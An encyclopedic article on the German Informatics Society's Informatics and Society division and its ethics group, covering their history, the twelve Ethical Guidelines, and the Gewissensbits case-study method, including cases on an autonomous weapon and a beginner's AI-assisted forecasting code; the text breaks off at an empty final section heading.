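# The German Informatics Society's Division for Informatics and Society and Its Ethics Group

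## What the division and its ethics group are, and how they arose

The Gesellschaft für Informatik (German Informatics Society, GI) is the largest learned society for computer science in the German-speaking countries. One of its 14 divisions, Informatik und Gesellschaft (Informatics and Society), studies the effects of computing on society. Within the division, the specialist group Informatik und Ethik (Informatics and Ethics) deals with moral problems of the profession. Its members write *Gewissensbits*, a column of fictional case studies that accompanies GI's Ethical Guidelines.

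The Presidium, GI's governing council, speaks for GI as a whole and adopts its guidelines and official recommendations. The division and its ethics group do not have this role. Members of the division also publish under their own names, so it is worth checking whether a statement comes from a member, the division or GI.

### How GI is organised

Twenty-five people founded GI in Bonn on 16 September 1969, on the margins of a meeting at the federal research ministry, which had initiated the founding. GI's fiftieth-anniversary brochure lists about 20,000 personal members (Gesellschaft für Informatik, 2019). A later leaflet for students, which includes examples of GI's work from 2025, lists 17,000 personal members and 230 corporate members. Both figures for personal membership are rounded, but they indicate a decline. In 2019, GI's president, Hannes Federrath, was already worried that people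 were becoming less attached to membership organisations.

Members can take part by subject or by region. The divisions cover broad fields such as artificial intelligence, databases or software engineering. More than 150 specialist groups (Fachgruppen) under them cover narrower subjects, and a division may also have working groups (Arbeitskreise). More than 30 regional groups hold local events.

Much of the Presidium's work is administrative. At the meeting documented in the Gesellschaft für Informatik's *GI-Präsidiumssitzung am 25./26. Juni 2026 in Siegburg* (2026), it proposed nine candidates to the members' meeting for the next Presidium election, confirmed the speakers of the software engineering division, approved two budgets and set the regular membership fee for 2027 at 129 euros. It also appointed Christine Hennig, speaker of Informatics and Society, to the committee that looks for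 executive board candidates.

The Presidium has working groups whose subjects can overlap with those of the divisions. Müller (2026), one of the nine candidates, has belonged since 2025 to the Presidium's working group on digital sovereignty. The division had already held a workshop on that subject at INFORMATIK 2024, GI's annual conference, and the Gesellschaft für Informatik (2024) circulated a report on it. An earlier overlap caused some friction. In a report on the years 1993 to 1998, the computing history group of the Gesellschaft für Informatik explained that it had chosen a cumbersome name partly to avoid competing with the Presidium's long-standing working group on the history of informatics, which at first had reservations about the new group.

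### The missile dispute and the founding of FIfF

The division's concern with professional responsibility goes back to a dispute over nuclear weapons. In 1983 millions of West Germans protested against NATO's plan to station nuclear medium-range missiles and cruise missiles there. Streibl (2009), in *Das Forum InformatikerInnen für Frieden und gesellschaftliche Verantwortung (FIfF) e.V*, describes how one profession after another formed its own peace organisation, with doctors and teachers doing so in 1982 and natural scientists in 1983. Computer scientists also objected to the census planned for 1983. In December of that year the Federal Constitutional Court prohibited it and formulated a right to informational self-determination, which lets people decide about the disclosure and use of their personal data.

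On 2 June 1984, about 250 computer professionals met at the University of Bonn and founded the Forum of Computer Scientists for Peace and Social Responsibility (FIfF). They modelled it on an American association, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which sent Joseph Weizenbaum and Alan Borning to the meeting. In their founding declaration, reprinted in part in FIfF-Kommunikation's *40 Jahre FIfF* (2024), the founders said they were responding to the militarisation of their field and the growing entanglement of information technology with armaments. Christiane Floyd, FIfF's first chair, recalls in the same issue that they were also worried about misguided uses of computers in civilian life, above all at work.

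FIfF's founders set up a separate association rather than a group inside GI because of the Presidium's stance, according to Wolfgang Coy, a computer scientist who helped write all three versions of the Ethical Guidelines. In *Kein Problem! Alles klar, oder …?* (2018), Coy writes that the Presidium declared during the missile debate that it was not responsible for ethical questions of computing, and that FIfF was founded in response. He adds that nobody can now establish how far the Presidium's stance reflected the members' wishes.

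Coy took part in the events and gave this account 34 years later, in a speech of thanks for FIfF's highest award. Streibl, who joined FIfF in 1988 and did not witness the founding, agrees on the date and political setting but explains the founding by the arms build-up alone. Streibl does not mention a refusal by the Presidium, so that claim rests on Coy's word. The two explanations are compatible, since people could have gathered in Bonn out of alarm about the missiles and formed their own association because GI had rebuffed them.

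GI's anniversary brochure does not help to test Coy's story. In it, Federrath writes that ethical considerations have always been on GI's agenda, which is hard to reconcile with that story. But the brochure's chronicle of the 1980s has no entries on the missile debate or FIfF, though it has entries on school competitions, the women's group and the Konrad Zuse Medal.

### From the responsibility group to the ethics group

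GI had a division for Informatics and Society, then known as Fachbereich 8 (Division 8), by July 1986 at the latest, when the division held a conference in Karlsruhe. Coy recounts that in 1987, after some members had asked for it and the Presidium had agreed, GI set up a group through the division called "Informatik und Verantwortung" (computing and responsibility). The group's paper of the same name appeared in *Informatik Spektrum*, then GI's members' magazine, and this work led to the first Ethical Guidelines in 1994.

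Coy links the change of heart to a change in membership. GI had begun as a mainly scientific body and turned towards the concerns of computing practitioners. Federrath likewise dates GI's growing engagement with development and application to the 1980s, and attributes it partly to a strong increase in members from business and other institutions. Neither shows that these new members were the ones who wanted an ethical code, so the link is plausible but unproven.

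The ethics group's starting date is less clear. Coy places its origin somewhere in the course of the guidelines' three versions (1994, 2004 and 2018). It was certainly active by 2009, when under Debora Weber-Wulff it began to practise discussing ethical conflicts instead of relying mainly on rules.

### Aims and specialist groups

The division set out its aims in *Informatik und Gesellschaft*, a July 2015 brochure from the Gesellschaft für Informatik. Its members analyse the preconditions, effects and consequences of computing in society. They work on social goals for the discipline and derive design criteria from them. They also want to point out undesirable developments and show how to design technology in a socially responsible way. This programme is more ambitious than observing from outside, because engineers can use design criteria to decide what to build.

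In the same brochure, the ethics group describes itself more combatively, as a *Stachel* (a thorn or goad) meant to stir up controversy. It does not regard itself as a supreme ethical authority and wants to prepare the ground for discussion. At that time, its members were also producing teaching materials and documents on plagiarism and scientific misconduct. Class, Ullrich and Trinitis (2022), in *Gewissensbits*, still describe the group's task as starting and encouraging debate on ethical problems of computing.

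The 2015 brochure lists seven specialist groups, and an eighth, on sustainability, has joined them since. In *inf14 ist veröffentlicht mit neuem Gewissensbits und weiteren Beiträgen aus dem FB*, a July 2026 message to the division's mailing list, Class names Nicole Wolf and Karolin Kappler as the sustainability group's speakers. Five of the eight groups were active in 2025 or 2026. The brochure is the latest evidence for the other three, which may have merged or dissolved since.

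| Specialist group | Subject | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Women and Informatics | Women as designers of information technology and as people affected by it | Annual meeting, 2026 |
| Informatics and Ethics | Ethical conflicts in computing; case studies and teaching materials | New case study, July 2026 |
| Sustainability | Ecological and social demands on the design and use of computing | Article by its speakers, July 2026 |
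| History of Informatics and Computers | History of the discipline, software, networks, computing occupations and everyday use | Conference, November 2025 |
| Internet and Society | Social, political and cultural effects of the internet | Work on digital authoritarianism, 2025 |
| Computer as Medium | The change in media brought about by digitisation | Brochure, 2015 |
| Informatics and Social Development | Effects of information technology in developing countries; communication between cultures | Brochure, 2015 |
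| Long-term Archiving | Preservation of digital cultural heritage, including its legal basis | Brochure, 2015 |

In 2015 the division also had three working groups, which covered inclusion in social media, the digital humanities and software patents. The patents group wanted the debate to be based on facts, whatever side people took, and expressly declined to promote software patents.

The women's group is among the oldest, though GI's publications date it differently. The student leaflet dates its work from the 1970s, while the anniversary brochure puts its founding in the 1980s. The group had about 300 members in 2019 and publishes a magazine, *Frauen machen Informatik*. The 2019 volume was devoted to sustainability and included an article by Vosseberg (2019) in *Informatik und Nachhaltigkeit*, so the subject was being discussed in the division well before the 2026 article by the sustainability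 group's speakers.

### Officers and the overlap with FIfF

In July 2026 Christine Hennig was the division's speaker, and Christina Class, a professor of computer science in Jena and a former speaker, was her deputy. *Gewissensbisse*, the ethics group's casebook, edited by Class, Coy and colleagues, lists Class as speaker of the division and a member of the ethics group, and Coy as a member of FIfF's advisory board.

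Such double roles are common. Coy estimated in 2018 that almost all FIfF members also belonged to GI, having stayed on after the split, and that most members of the ethics group belonged to FIfF. He was the division's speaker in 1994 when he told FIfF's annual conference in Bremen that FIfF should remain a political watchdog. Karin Vosseberg, who wrote on sustainability for the women's group's magazine, helped organise FIfF's 2024 conference on the same theme. The people who founded FIfF as a rival forum in 1984 thus overlapped considerably with those who later built up ethics inside GI.

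The two organisations still behave differently. In a greeting for FIfF's fortieth birthday, printed in FIfF-Kommunikation, Class wrote on the division's behalf that FIfF can speak out on matters where a learned society finds this difficult. She thanked FIfF for joint activities and for the occasional friction. She was frankly admitting that a division inside a large association gives up some freedom to speak out. In exchange, it gets a route to the Presidium, and the 1987 group and the guidelines that followed show that this route could work.

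### Conferences, early and recent

The division's early conferences dealt with work and power. dblp's *Informatik und Gesellschaft*, a page in a bibliographic database, lists Theo Schröder's edited proceedings of the Karlsruhe meeting on work and information technology, held from 15 to 17 July 1986. The next conference listed under the division's name, "Informatik cui bono?" (computing, for whose benefit?), took place in Freiburg from 23 to 26 September 1992. Werner Langenheder, Günter Müller and Britta Schinzel edited the volume. According to Streibl, by the mid-1990s several universities had made "informatics and society" part of the computing degree, and some had professors for it.

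More recently the specialist groups have done much of the organising. On 7 and 8 November 2025 the computing history group and the Historical Institute of Paderborn University held "Computer in Deutschland" at the HNF in Paderborn. The conference marked the centenary of the computer entrepreneur Heinz Nixdorf and presented new research on Germany's digital history and on computer archaeology. Between conferences the group meets online every quarter. The Gesellschaft für Informatik's *Einladung zum nächsten Fachgruppentreffen Quarterly der GI-Fachgruppe Informatik- und Computergeschichte* (2025) is an invitation to the February 2025 meeting.

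A month after Paderborn, on 5 and 6 December 2025, the Academy for Political Education in Tutzing hosted a conference on whether society is on the way to digital authoritarianism and on current social and ethical questions of digitisation. Hennig announced it to the division. The Internet and Society group was working on digital authoritarianism that year, so it was probably the academy's partner. In 2026, the women's group made preserving democracy the theme of its annual meeting and treated digital violence as a challenge for society. Hennig's announcement of March 2026 is in the Gesellschaft für Informatik's list archive.

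### What the mailing list circulates

That archive is public and goes back to February 2022. The Gesellschaft für Informatik's *Informatik und Gesellschaft* (2025) contains the messages from October 2025, a fairly typical month. Three people started four discussions, and nobody else joined in. One message was the invitation to Paderborn, and another was a call for chapters for a book on artificial intelligence and psychological well-being. Class forwarded an invitation to FIfF's conference in Vienna on digital humanism.

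The fourth was more political. On 7 October Class pointed readers to a petition by the campaign organisation Campact against "chat control", an EU proposal for scanning private messages that was due for a decision that week. She said that GI had publicly opposed the plan and linked to its press releases. She added her own argument that developments in the United States and the strength of a suspected far-right party in German parliaments make confidential communication more important. She left it to readers whether to sign.

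Other messages pass on calls for papers, including one that the Gesellschaft für Informatik archived in September 2025 for a journal issue on sixty years of ELIZA, Weizenbaum's early chatbot. Class also announces new issues of *.inf*, GI's members' magazine, when members of the division have written for it. In the July 2026 issue, Hennig, Wolf, Kappler and Ina Schieferdecker argue that whether artificial intelligence helps or harms the climate depends on how it is designed and used. In the same issue, Nicola Marsden, who is surveying women in IT across Germany, and Edna Kropp, a former speaker of the women's group, discussed why many women who enter the field soon leave it. Between November 2025 and early July 2026 the list carried fewer than ten threads, nearly all of them announcements, so it hosts little of the controversy that the ethics group wants to stir up.

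## What the Ethical Guidelines ask of a computing professional

GI's Ethical Guidelines consist of a preamble and twelve short articles. The current version, dated 29 June 2018, is meant primarily for GI's members, but the preamble also offers guidance to everyone who designs, makes, operates or uses IT systems (Gesellschaft für Informatik, 2018). Under the guidelines, responsible members maintain their competence and judgement, answer for the social effects of their work and stand up for human dignity, if necessary against a client or a law.

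### Three versions since 1994

German engineers had an ethical code long before computer scientists did. A few years after the Second World War, a small group in the Association of German Engineers wrote an "engineer's creed", which placed the honour of the profession above purely economic advantage. Coy finds its language old-fashioned, but considers it FIfF's reference document within German engineering.

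GI's first guidelines followed in 1994 from the work of the 1987 responsibility group. GI polled its members on the text, and Coy recalls perhaps 20 votes against and hundreds in favour. He concedes that not everyone answers such a poll, so the result shows little opposition rather than broad support. Rödiger and Wilhelm (1996) published an eight-page article on the guidelines, *Zu den Ethischen Leitlinien der Gesellschaft für Informatik*, in *Informatik Spektrum*.

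GI revised the text in 2004 (considerably, according to Coy) and again in 2018. For the 2018 version, the drafters worked through about 150 contributions from a discussion held partly online. Stefan Ullrich, a computer scientist and philosopher from the ethics group, guided the work together with GI's president. The Presidium spent an evening of one of its meetings on the text and adopted it with small final changes. The president of the Swiss informatics society, which was revising its own guidelines, took part in the ethics group. Don Gotterbarn of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large international society, also asked in detail what GI was doing.

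The wording may not have been settled by the end of June. In his 2018 speech, Coy said the Presidium had given its final approval that week, but slides the Gesellschaft für Informatik (2018) issued in July differ slightly from the published brochure. In the slides, members "take into account" the relevant law, while in the brochure they "observe" it, which is stricter.

At least two parts of the preamble must be newer than the 1994 version. The preamble refers to the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which the EU proclaimed in 2000. It also refers to a right that the Federal Constitutional Court formulated only in 2008, so the 2018 revision was the first that could include it.

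GI still uses this version. Federrath (2025) listed the same twelve articles in an October lecture on responsibility in Hamburg. In September 2025, issue 11 of *.inf* carried an article on the guidelines, which Class announced on GI's mailing list for the division. No subject line on that list up to July 2026 indicates another revision.

### The preamble and its two data rights

The preamble ties members' conduct to the values behind the German constitution and the EU Charter, above all human dignity. If state, social or private norms contradict these values, members must raise the matter. They also promise to promote, through their own actions, the rights to informational self-determination and to the confidentiality and integrity of IT systems.

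The right to informational self-determination comes from the Constitutional Court's census judgment of 15 December 1983. The court reasoned that computers can combine individually harmless details into a profile of a person, so no personal data are trivial any more. People who cannot tell what others know about them may also stop exercising their freedoms, for instance by staying away from a political meeting. The state may therefore limit the right only on a clear legal basis and for an overriding public interest. The court accepted most of the census questions but struck down provisions that would have let authorities use the answers for other purposes, such as correcting population registers.

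On 27 February 2008 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court overturned a North Rhine-Westphalia law that allowed the state's domestic intelligence agency to break into computers secretly. Existing rights didn't fully protect people against this. They covered messages in transit, the home, and the collection and use of data (informational self-determination), but someone who breaks into a private computer or phone can reach a large part of its owner's life in one step. The court therefore protected the system itself against spying (confidentiality) and tampering (integrity). It allowed secret intrusion only where facts point to a concrete danger to an exceptionally important interest, such as a person's life, and in principle only with a judge's approval.

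State spyware was still under discussion when GI revised its guidelines, and FIfF-Kommunikation's *Staatstrojaner* (2018) was a whole issue on it. Fundamental rights of this kind primarily bind the state, but under the preamble members are to promote them in any job, including at a private company. A programmer who never handles personal data may still have to think about integrity, for example when a customer wants a hidden way into a product.

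The preamble also commits members to organisations free of discrimination and to systems that take account of people's different needs. It ends with the caveat that the articles are deliberately open, because there can be no final instructions or rigid rules for moral action.

### The twelve articles

The first three articles treat competence as a moral duty. Under Article 1, members keep up with their field and criticise its state of the art constructively. Article 2 extends the duty of competence to communication and to the field in which people will use a system. To judge a system's effects, members must be willing to understand the rights, needs and interests of the people affected. Under Article 3, members know and observe the relevant law and help shape new law where they have the expertise. Much of this concerns everyday work. In a first-year lecture in Freiburg, Nebel (2017) asked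 whether underestimating a project's costs is an ethical problem, and whether a computer scientist must always do what the customer wants.

Article 4 is about judgement. Members should question what they do, both individually and with others, and recognise the limits of their own judgement.

Articles 5 and 6 cover the workplace. Members support decent working conditions, with room for training and a say in the work, and press for organisations in which people can take responsibility alone or jointly. This belongs in an ethical code partly because, according to the introduction to the casebook by Class and colleagues, many people with a moral doubt at work have no suitable place, person or time to discuss it, and such talks are hardly possible in a very competitive environment.

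Under Article 7, teachers of computing are to encourage critical thinking and set an example, and learners are to demand this of them. Kunau and Kienle (2022) structured a bachelor's course at Dortmund's university of applied sciences around the guidelines, as they describe in *Die ethischen Leitlinien der GI als Rahmen für Informatik und Gesellschaft*. Article 8 requires researchers to follow good scientific practice, be open about criticism and conflicts of interest, discuss the effects of their work and make the limits of research understandable. It is also one of the few articles expanded in a more detailed document, the Gesellschaft für Informatik's separate guideline on good scientific practice.

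Article 9, on civil courage, is the most demanding. Members should defend human dignity even when no law or contract requires it, or when one hinders it. This also applies when duties to a client conflict with responsibility towards other people affected. In justified exceptional cases, their duty can include telling the public about wrongdoing.

According to Class and colleagues, the guidelines make moral judgement the highest standard and require professionals to point out abuses even when this breaches legal agreements. That is right if it means raising a problem, which the preamble requires. But Article 9 makes going public only an option, and only in exceptional cases, so a member who complains internally and then stops has not clearly broken the guidelines.

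Under Article 10, members bear responsibility for the social effects of their work and should use it to improve living conditions, locally and globally. The article also covers their influence on how a system is positioned, marketed and developed further. Under Article 11, members work towards giving the people affected by a system an appropriate part in designing it and setting the terms of its use, especially if others can use it to influence, control or monitor them. Article 12 describes GI's own role, which is to encourage members to follow the guidelines and to try to mediate in conflicts.

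### A hard case: the assistance system as "killbot"

Constanze Kurz and Debora Weber-Wulff, two members of the ethics group, published "Assistenzsystem als Killbot?" in *Informatik Spektrum* in early 2018, a few months before the new guidelines. Class and colleagues reprinted it in their casebook. In it, Ansgar has just finished his master's degree and taken a job with an arms manufacturer. He doesn't particularly like the military, but he has student debts and liked the firm when he wrote his thesis there. The firm builds tracked vehicles with mounted defensive weapons.

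Ansgar and two older colleagues, Sabine and Ingo, have written software that recognises objects from sensor data. It shows soldiers in real time what is in front of them, and at night it recognises objects far better than they can. Management then issues a new specification that requires the team to connect the software directly to the firing mechanism. The weapon is to fire by itself if the software identifies a target with very high probability and calculates that it is neither a civilian nor an animal.

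Sabine refuses at once and applies for a transfer to the firm's civilian branch. Ingo thinks the software might protect more civilians than a soldier could, though he wants much more research on when it may fire. Ansgar finds both of them old-fashioned. He expects software to take over many split-second decisions anyway, and does not see how a soldier in the dark could do better.

Under Article 9, the team cannot justify the change by the specification alone. The employer has ordered it and the team's contracts presumably cover it, but the team also has a responsibility towards the people in front of the weapon, who are "otherwise affected". Whether the change violates human dignity is harder to say. For Sabine, that depends on whether a soldier sees the result and then decides, while Ingo looks at how many people survive. Someone who shares Ingo's view could accept all of Article 9 and carry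 on programming. It is also unclear whether Sabine has done enough. Her transfer means she no longer takes part, but the firm can build the weapon without her. Article 9 contains no test for when such a case is exceptional enough to go public, and doing so would probably require her to reveal military secrets.

Under Article 10, Ansgar cannot leave the matter to the army, because he helped create the software and the article covers further development such as adapting it for a new purpose. Class and colleagues give a reason for this in their introduction, where they argue that a computer cannot decide anything. It calculates, and somebody then interprets the result. In the new system nobody interprets the result before the shot, so on their view the decision moves back to the people who choose the targets and set the required probability, including Ansgar. Article 10 does not provide a way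 to weigh the effects, such as fewer mistakes at night, which would count in favour of the weapon, against others that would count against it. Armies might, for example, fire more readily because no soldier has to pull the trigger, and Ansgar could not see this in the recognition rates he relies on.

Article 11 is the hardest to apply. The team could consult the soldiers who will work beside the vehicle and ask humanitarian organisations to speak for civilians, but it can hardly consult the enemy's vehicle crews. The article's list of especially sensitive systems also does not mention weapons, although the civilian versions of the software could well be used for surveillance. "Appropriate" participation might thus improve the product without giving those at greatest risk any say.

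The case is still relevant. In December 2025, *inf12 mit den neuen Gewissensbits und weiteren interessanten Beiträgen* (Class, 2025) announced an article by Karl Hans Bläsius on who is in command when military systems decide faster than people can control them. Sabine faces this problem too, because a soldier who has half a second to confirm a target is a weak safeguard.

### Whether a code without sanctions changes anything

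The main objection to the guidelines is that their wording is open to interpretation and GI does not punish anyone who ignores them. Ansgar could read all twelve articles, disagree with Sabine and suffer no consequences. The preamble commits members to comply, but Article 12 provides only for encouragement and mediation, and an employer need not accept GI as a mediator.

ACM's members accept its code when they join, and ACM can expel them for violating it. The British Computer Society (BCS) can also discipline and expel members. Coy recalls that expulsion from BCS used to bar people from certain posts, for example in the public sector, though in 2018 he was not sure whether it still did. He says GI has no such powers. Even so, a developer expelled from ACM can usually keep working, since most programmers don't need a society's permission to work.

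ACM's language has meanwhile moved closer to GI's. According to Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, the 2018 code uses the term "ethical principles" where the earlier one had "moral imperatives" because the principles should guide decisions and are not rules to follow unthinkingly. An accompanying ACM booklet contains worked examples and refers readers to a collection of case studies.

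*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment on whether reading such a code affects decisions. The participants, 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States, imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told a control group of 34 students and 56 professionals that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the other 29 students and 49 professionals that the backbone was the ACM code, showed them a short version and let them open the full text.

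Everyone then responded to 11short dilemmas on topics such as collecting user data, code quality and the responsibility to report a problem. Most were adapted from questions that developers had posted online. Participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups in any of the dilemmas, among either students or professionals. The result held when they excluded students who had barely looked at the material.

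This is a serious finding for anyone who expects reading a code to change people's decisions, but it has limits. The study measured what people said they would do. Its control group had also heard an appeal to ethics, so the study compared a code with a general exhortation. The groups were also small. In the dilemma about reporting, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first of the two options, against 59% of the control group. Among students the figures were 79% and 68%. With 11 dilemmas, some gaps will appear by chance, so these figures are not evidence of an effect, but a study this small could easily miss a modest one. Earlier research outside computing is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect.

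A side result is more encouraging for GI's approach. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software recognised official tests and reduced a car's pollution only while they lasted. Twelve of the 63 students and 42 of the 105 professionals were willing to write such software. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards were willing to do so. The researchers had not assigned knowledge of the scandal at random, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. Still, the researchers suggest that well-known cases might influence developers where principles do not. One of the three researchers, Emerson Murphy-Hill, told their university, NC State (2018), that ACM's effort to keep its code up to date was admirable, but that the profession now had to find out what does promote ethical behaviour.

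Coy replies that GI meant its guidelines as common ground for discussion, never as Ten Commandments. Class and colleagues add that no algorithm can solve an ethical problem, because people have to work it out in discussion. They do not consider every answer equally good. They hold that immoral behaviour exists, and they start all their deliberations from the inviolability of human dignity.

This is a good defence of the open wording. It also explains why sanctions would fit the text badly, since GI could hardly expel a member for involving the people affected less than "appropriately". The argument is a weaker answer to the worry about people who do not care, because nobody has to join the discussion and those who do are probably more conscientious. McNamara and colleagues tested developers who read a code alone and then answered a questionnaire, so their study does not show what happens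 when colleagues such as Sabine, Ingo and Ansgar discuss a case together, which is where GI expects its guidelines to make a difference.

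## How the ethics group uses case studies to train judgement

Each case in the *Gewissensbits* column stops at a difficult moment and ends with questions, and the ethics group publishes no answers to them. Its members have written roughly 90 cases since August 2009, and they want readers to argue about them with other people.

### Why ethics needs a conversation

Coy set out the reasoning in his 2018 speech, which starts from the history of logic. Since Euclid, mathematicians have been able to work alone, because a proof holds whether or not anyone replies to it. Leibniz hoped that people could settle quarrels in the same way, by calculating who was right. Coy thinks such monologue suits mathematics but not ethics, where people who disagree have to find a solution together. He also blames it for ordinary engineering failures, such as systems that turn out wrong because nobody talked through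 the requirements.

The group based its alternative partly on courses in critical thinking, which have a tradition in the United States, England and Scandinavia. These courses teach school pupils and first-year students to reason clearly while staying open to what others say. Coy names Edward Glaser, who wrote up his experiments at Columbia University in 1941, as one of the inventors. He credits Debora Weber-Wulff with pushing the ethics group to take up the idea.

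The other source is the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who treats dialogue as a way for people of good will to reach an understanding. The group borrowed from him the demand that speakers disclose their interests. At a minimum, Coy says, anyone asked in whose interest they are speaking must answer truthfully, and nobody may lie to the others to push a decision through. Participants must also accept that there are facts, and their arguments must be logically sound.

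Disclosure is easy in a seminar, where nobody has much to lose. At work, a team leader whose bonus depends on a release date has a good reason not to mention it, and the others in the discussion may work for her. People can learn from the exercise what an honest discussion is like, but it can't give them the standing to insist on one in their jobs.

### From "all clear" to a dispute about the facts

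A discussion begins with an outline of the problem. The participants then describe the case openly, discuss it and summarise their progress. Ideally they reach a consensus and can act on it together. For practice, three or four people receive a case about one page long and have to work out whether anything needs to be done, what that would be and how to decide.

In Coy's experience, these discussions often take a similar course. At first everybody says the case is clear. Someone then asks one participant to explain what is clear, and as soon as she does, another objects that she has the facts wrong or has overlooked something, and the others join in. Coy once discussed such a "clear" case with GI's president, and after three quarters of an hour they had worked out what the case was about but had no solution.

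This is one experienced moderator's impression, and the format probably contributes to the effect. A one-page story leaves out many details, so readers fill the gaps differently, whereas colleagues in a real dispute could check the contract or the test results. Still, it is useful for people to discover that they agreed on a verdict before they agreed on what had happened.

Coy did not want a machine to do this work. A week before the speech, he had come across a system that used a search engine to collect arguments on controversial questions, and he told his audience it would never work. That prediction now looks wrong, since language models produce such arguments easily. His better reason was that people acquire this kind of insight by talking to each other, and a finished list of arguments does not give them that practice.

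### Two casebooks, a column and a blog

The group published its first casebook, also called *Gewissensbisse*, in October 2009. Its subtitle named biometrics, data protection and intellectual property. The column had begun in *Informatik Spektrum* that August with a case on biometrics, according to the group's blog, Gewissensbits. The blog lists every case with its date and nearly always its authors. Eight of the nine cases the column carried in 2009 and 2010 also appear in the book.

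The column normally appeared six times a year until December 2022, when the group announced the column's move. Since March 2023 it has appeared in *.inf*, with four cases a year through 2025 and two in 2026 as of July.

Readers can comment on the cases on the blog. In 2022 a reader who had read the June case and wanted to respond complained there that he or she could not find it online. A reply signed with Weber-Wulff's initials explained that a case went onto the blog only once the next one had appeared in the journal. This delay of about two months was long for a column meant to start discussions. The move seems to have solved the problem, since Class could link to both the magazine and the blog when she announced the December 2025 case.

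The second casebook, from 2023, contains 50 cases in alphabetical order and an index that sorts them under 12 headings, from robotics to weapons. It has separate teaching notes for schools, universities and working life, and Class and colleagues also had company workshops in mind. They describe the aim as training an "ethical negotiation muscle". The Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin centre for research on the networked society, paid for open access, and GI contributed money. Anyone may copy and adapt the text, even commercially, if they credit it.

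### Who writes the cases

Usually two or three members draft a case and send it to the group's active members for comments. Thirteen people wrote the 14 cases published between March 2023 and July 2026, but 12 of the cases have at least one of the casebook's eight editors as an author. Four of the editors are current or retired professors. The others include Constanze Kurz, a spokeswoman for the hackers' association Chaos Computer Club, and Otto Obert, who founded a start-up and also teaches.

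Such a small circle can miss things, as Class and colleagues admitted in their June 2022 case, "Abgehängt?" (left behind?). In it, Andreas tells his old classmates about his new ticket app for local transport, which always finds the cheapest fare. Most ticket machines are to disappear. He worked with an association for older and disabled people to make the app accessible. Nadia, who has a doctorate and works in a supermarket for the minimum wage, points out that not everyone can afford a recent phone.

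In the last question, the authors ask whether good intentions justify writing about poverty without involving anyone affected by it, as they did when they ran out of time. They say this happens too often, and not only in this column. Good intentions hardly justify it under the Ethical Guidelines, which call for affected people to take part in design. The omission also matters for the method, because four financially comfortable participants can easily reach a consensus that Nadia would reject.

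### From biometrics to AI

The early cases are mostly about who collects data and who gets to see them, in settings such as medical records, job applications, online banking and spyware. Cases about machines that act with some independence appeared quite soon, starting with drones in April 2011 and a self-driving car in December 2015, followed by the "Killbot" case in 2018 and a supermarket robot in 2020. The index of the 2023 casebook has a separate heading for AI and automated decisions.

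The German abbreviation for AI, KI, first appeared in a case title in December 2023, when Weber-Wulff and Kurz wrote about a pastoral conversation with an AI. Based on their titles and the group's announcements, at least five of the 14 cases since the move to *.inf* deal with AI, not counting "Die Rentnerin und der Roboter" (the pensioner and the robot) from July 2023. Three of the five appeared between July 2025 and July 2026.

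Privacy is still a theme in the cases. The first case in *.inf* raised the question "protection or surveillance?", and one from September 2025 is titled "relaxation only under supervision". The computing professionals in the stories now also use AI for their own work, so the question of who is responsible for a system first arises within the team that builds it.

### A worked case: code that nobody can explain

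The March 2024 case by Class, Obert and Rehak, titled *Scenario* in its English version, is about André, who has just finished a bachelor's degree in business and information technology. Statistics, programming and AI were not his strong points. For his thesis he took most of his code from blogs and a sharing platform called CoDev, and later from CoDev's AI tool, Easy-AI-Code-Pilot. The company where he wrote the thesis gave him a glowing reference.

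André has worked at Smart4All, a small software firm, for three weeks. His team leader, Verena, asks him to build a forecast of incoming orders for BioRetail, a distributor of organic products. André hints that this is not really his field and says he relied on CoDev and the AI tool for his thesis. Verena grins and replies that everyone does that nowadays.

André puts the program together from snippets he finds online and suggestions from the tool. He tests several models and documents his work, and the results look convincing. But he is not sure that he has assigned all the data correctly, and he has not strictly separated the data for training, validation and testing. This is a serious mistake, because a model trained on the test data can score well without being able to predict anything new. Because time is short, he pushes his doubts aside.

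Three weeks later BioRetail's representative, Geraldine, complains that the forecasts made no sense when she fed in more recent data. She and her IT staff then found that parts of the program relied on different features of the data and that the methods did not fit together. She doubts that Smart4All can handle the larger job of integrating BioRetail's software. Verena and Frederic, who manages the client's account, ask André to explain.

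The discussion questions begin with what such tools are good for and what principles people should follow in using them. The next questions are whether André should have been clearer about his limits, what Verena should have done better, and who is most to blame. Others are whether CoDev bears responsibility for offering the tool for free, whether a written warning is enough, and how to judge Verena's behaviour in front of the client. The last is whether anyone can build ethical principles into AI at all.

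Algorithmic accountability means that identifiable people can explain what an automated system does and answer for it. Everyone at Smart4All can identify André, but he probably cannot explain the program because he never fully understood its pieces. Verena can explain how he got the job, but she leaves him to answer for the program.

When André took the job, he told Verena how he worked, though too softly, and refusing an assignment is a lot to ask of someone three weeks into a post. She knew enough to find him help. Later he knew that he had skipped a basic safeguard, but she didn't know. Keeping quiet about that is much harder to excuse, even for a beginner.

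Verena failed mainly in how she organised the work. She gave a beginner a job for an important client, and the story mentions no experienced colleague checking the result before delivery. The case study's questions do not address Frederic's part, although someone in his position might be expected to know how the firm checks what it sells. BioRetail could have tested the program on recent data before accepting it, but a customer paying for expertise should not have to provide that expertise itself. CoDev's warning is a weak defence if the people most likely to misuse the tool are also the least able to recognise bad code.

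Reasonable readers will disagree about how much the AI matters here. André also copied code from blogs, and a careless programmer could have made the same mess without AI, so some will conclude that Smart4All just needs proper reviews. The German government takes a similar view of its own software. *Vibe-Coding im Amt* (Krempl, 2026) reports that the government, answering a parliamentary question, said it cares about the quality of the finished product rather than the tool used to make it. The government's standard contract terms do not oblige suppliers to disclose AI-written code. The federal IT centre scans source code for known weaknesses, tests it and holds regular reviews.

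Other readers will reply that AI tools let people deliver work far beyond what they understand, which changes the reviewer's job. A reviewer could once ask the author why a line was there. If the author doesn't know, the reviewer may be the first person to think about it, and that takes more time and skill than a quick second look. BioRetail was enthusiastic until its data changed, so judging the finished product was not enough. With disclosure, a reviewer or customer would at least know where to look harder, and disclosing takes little effort.

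### The AI cases of 2025 and 2026

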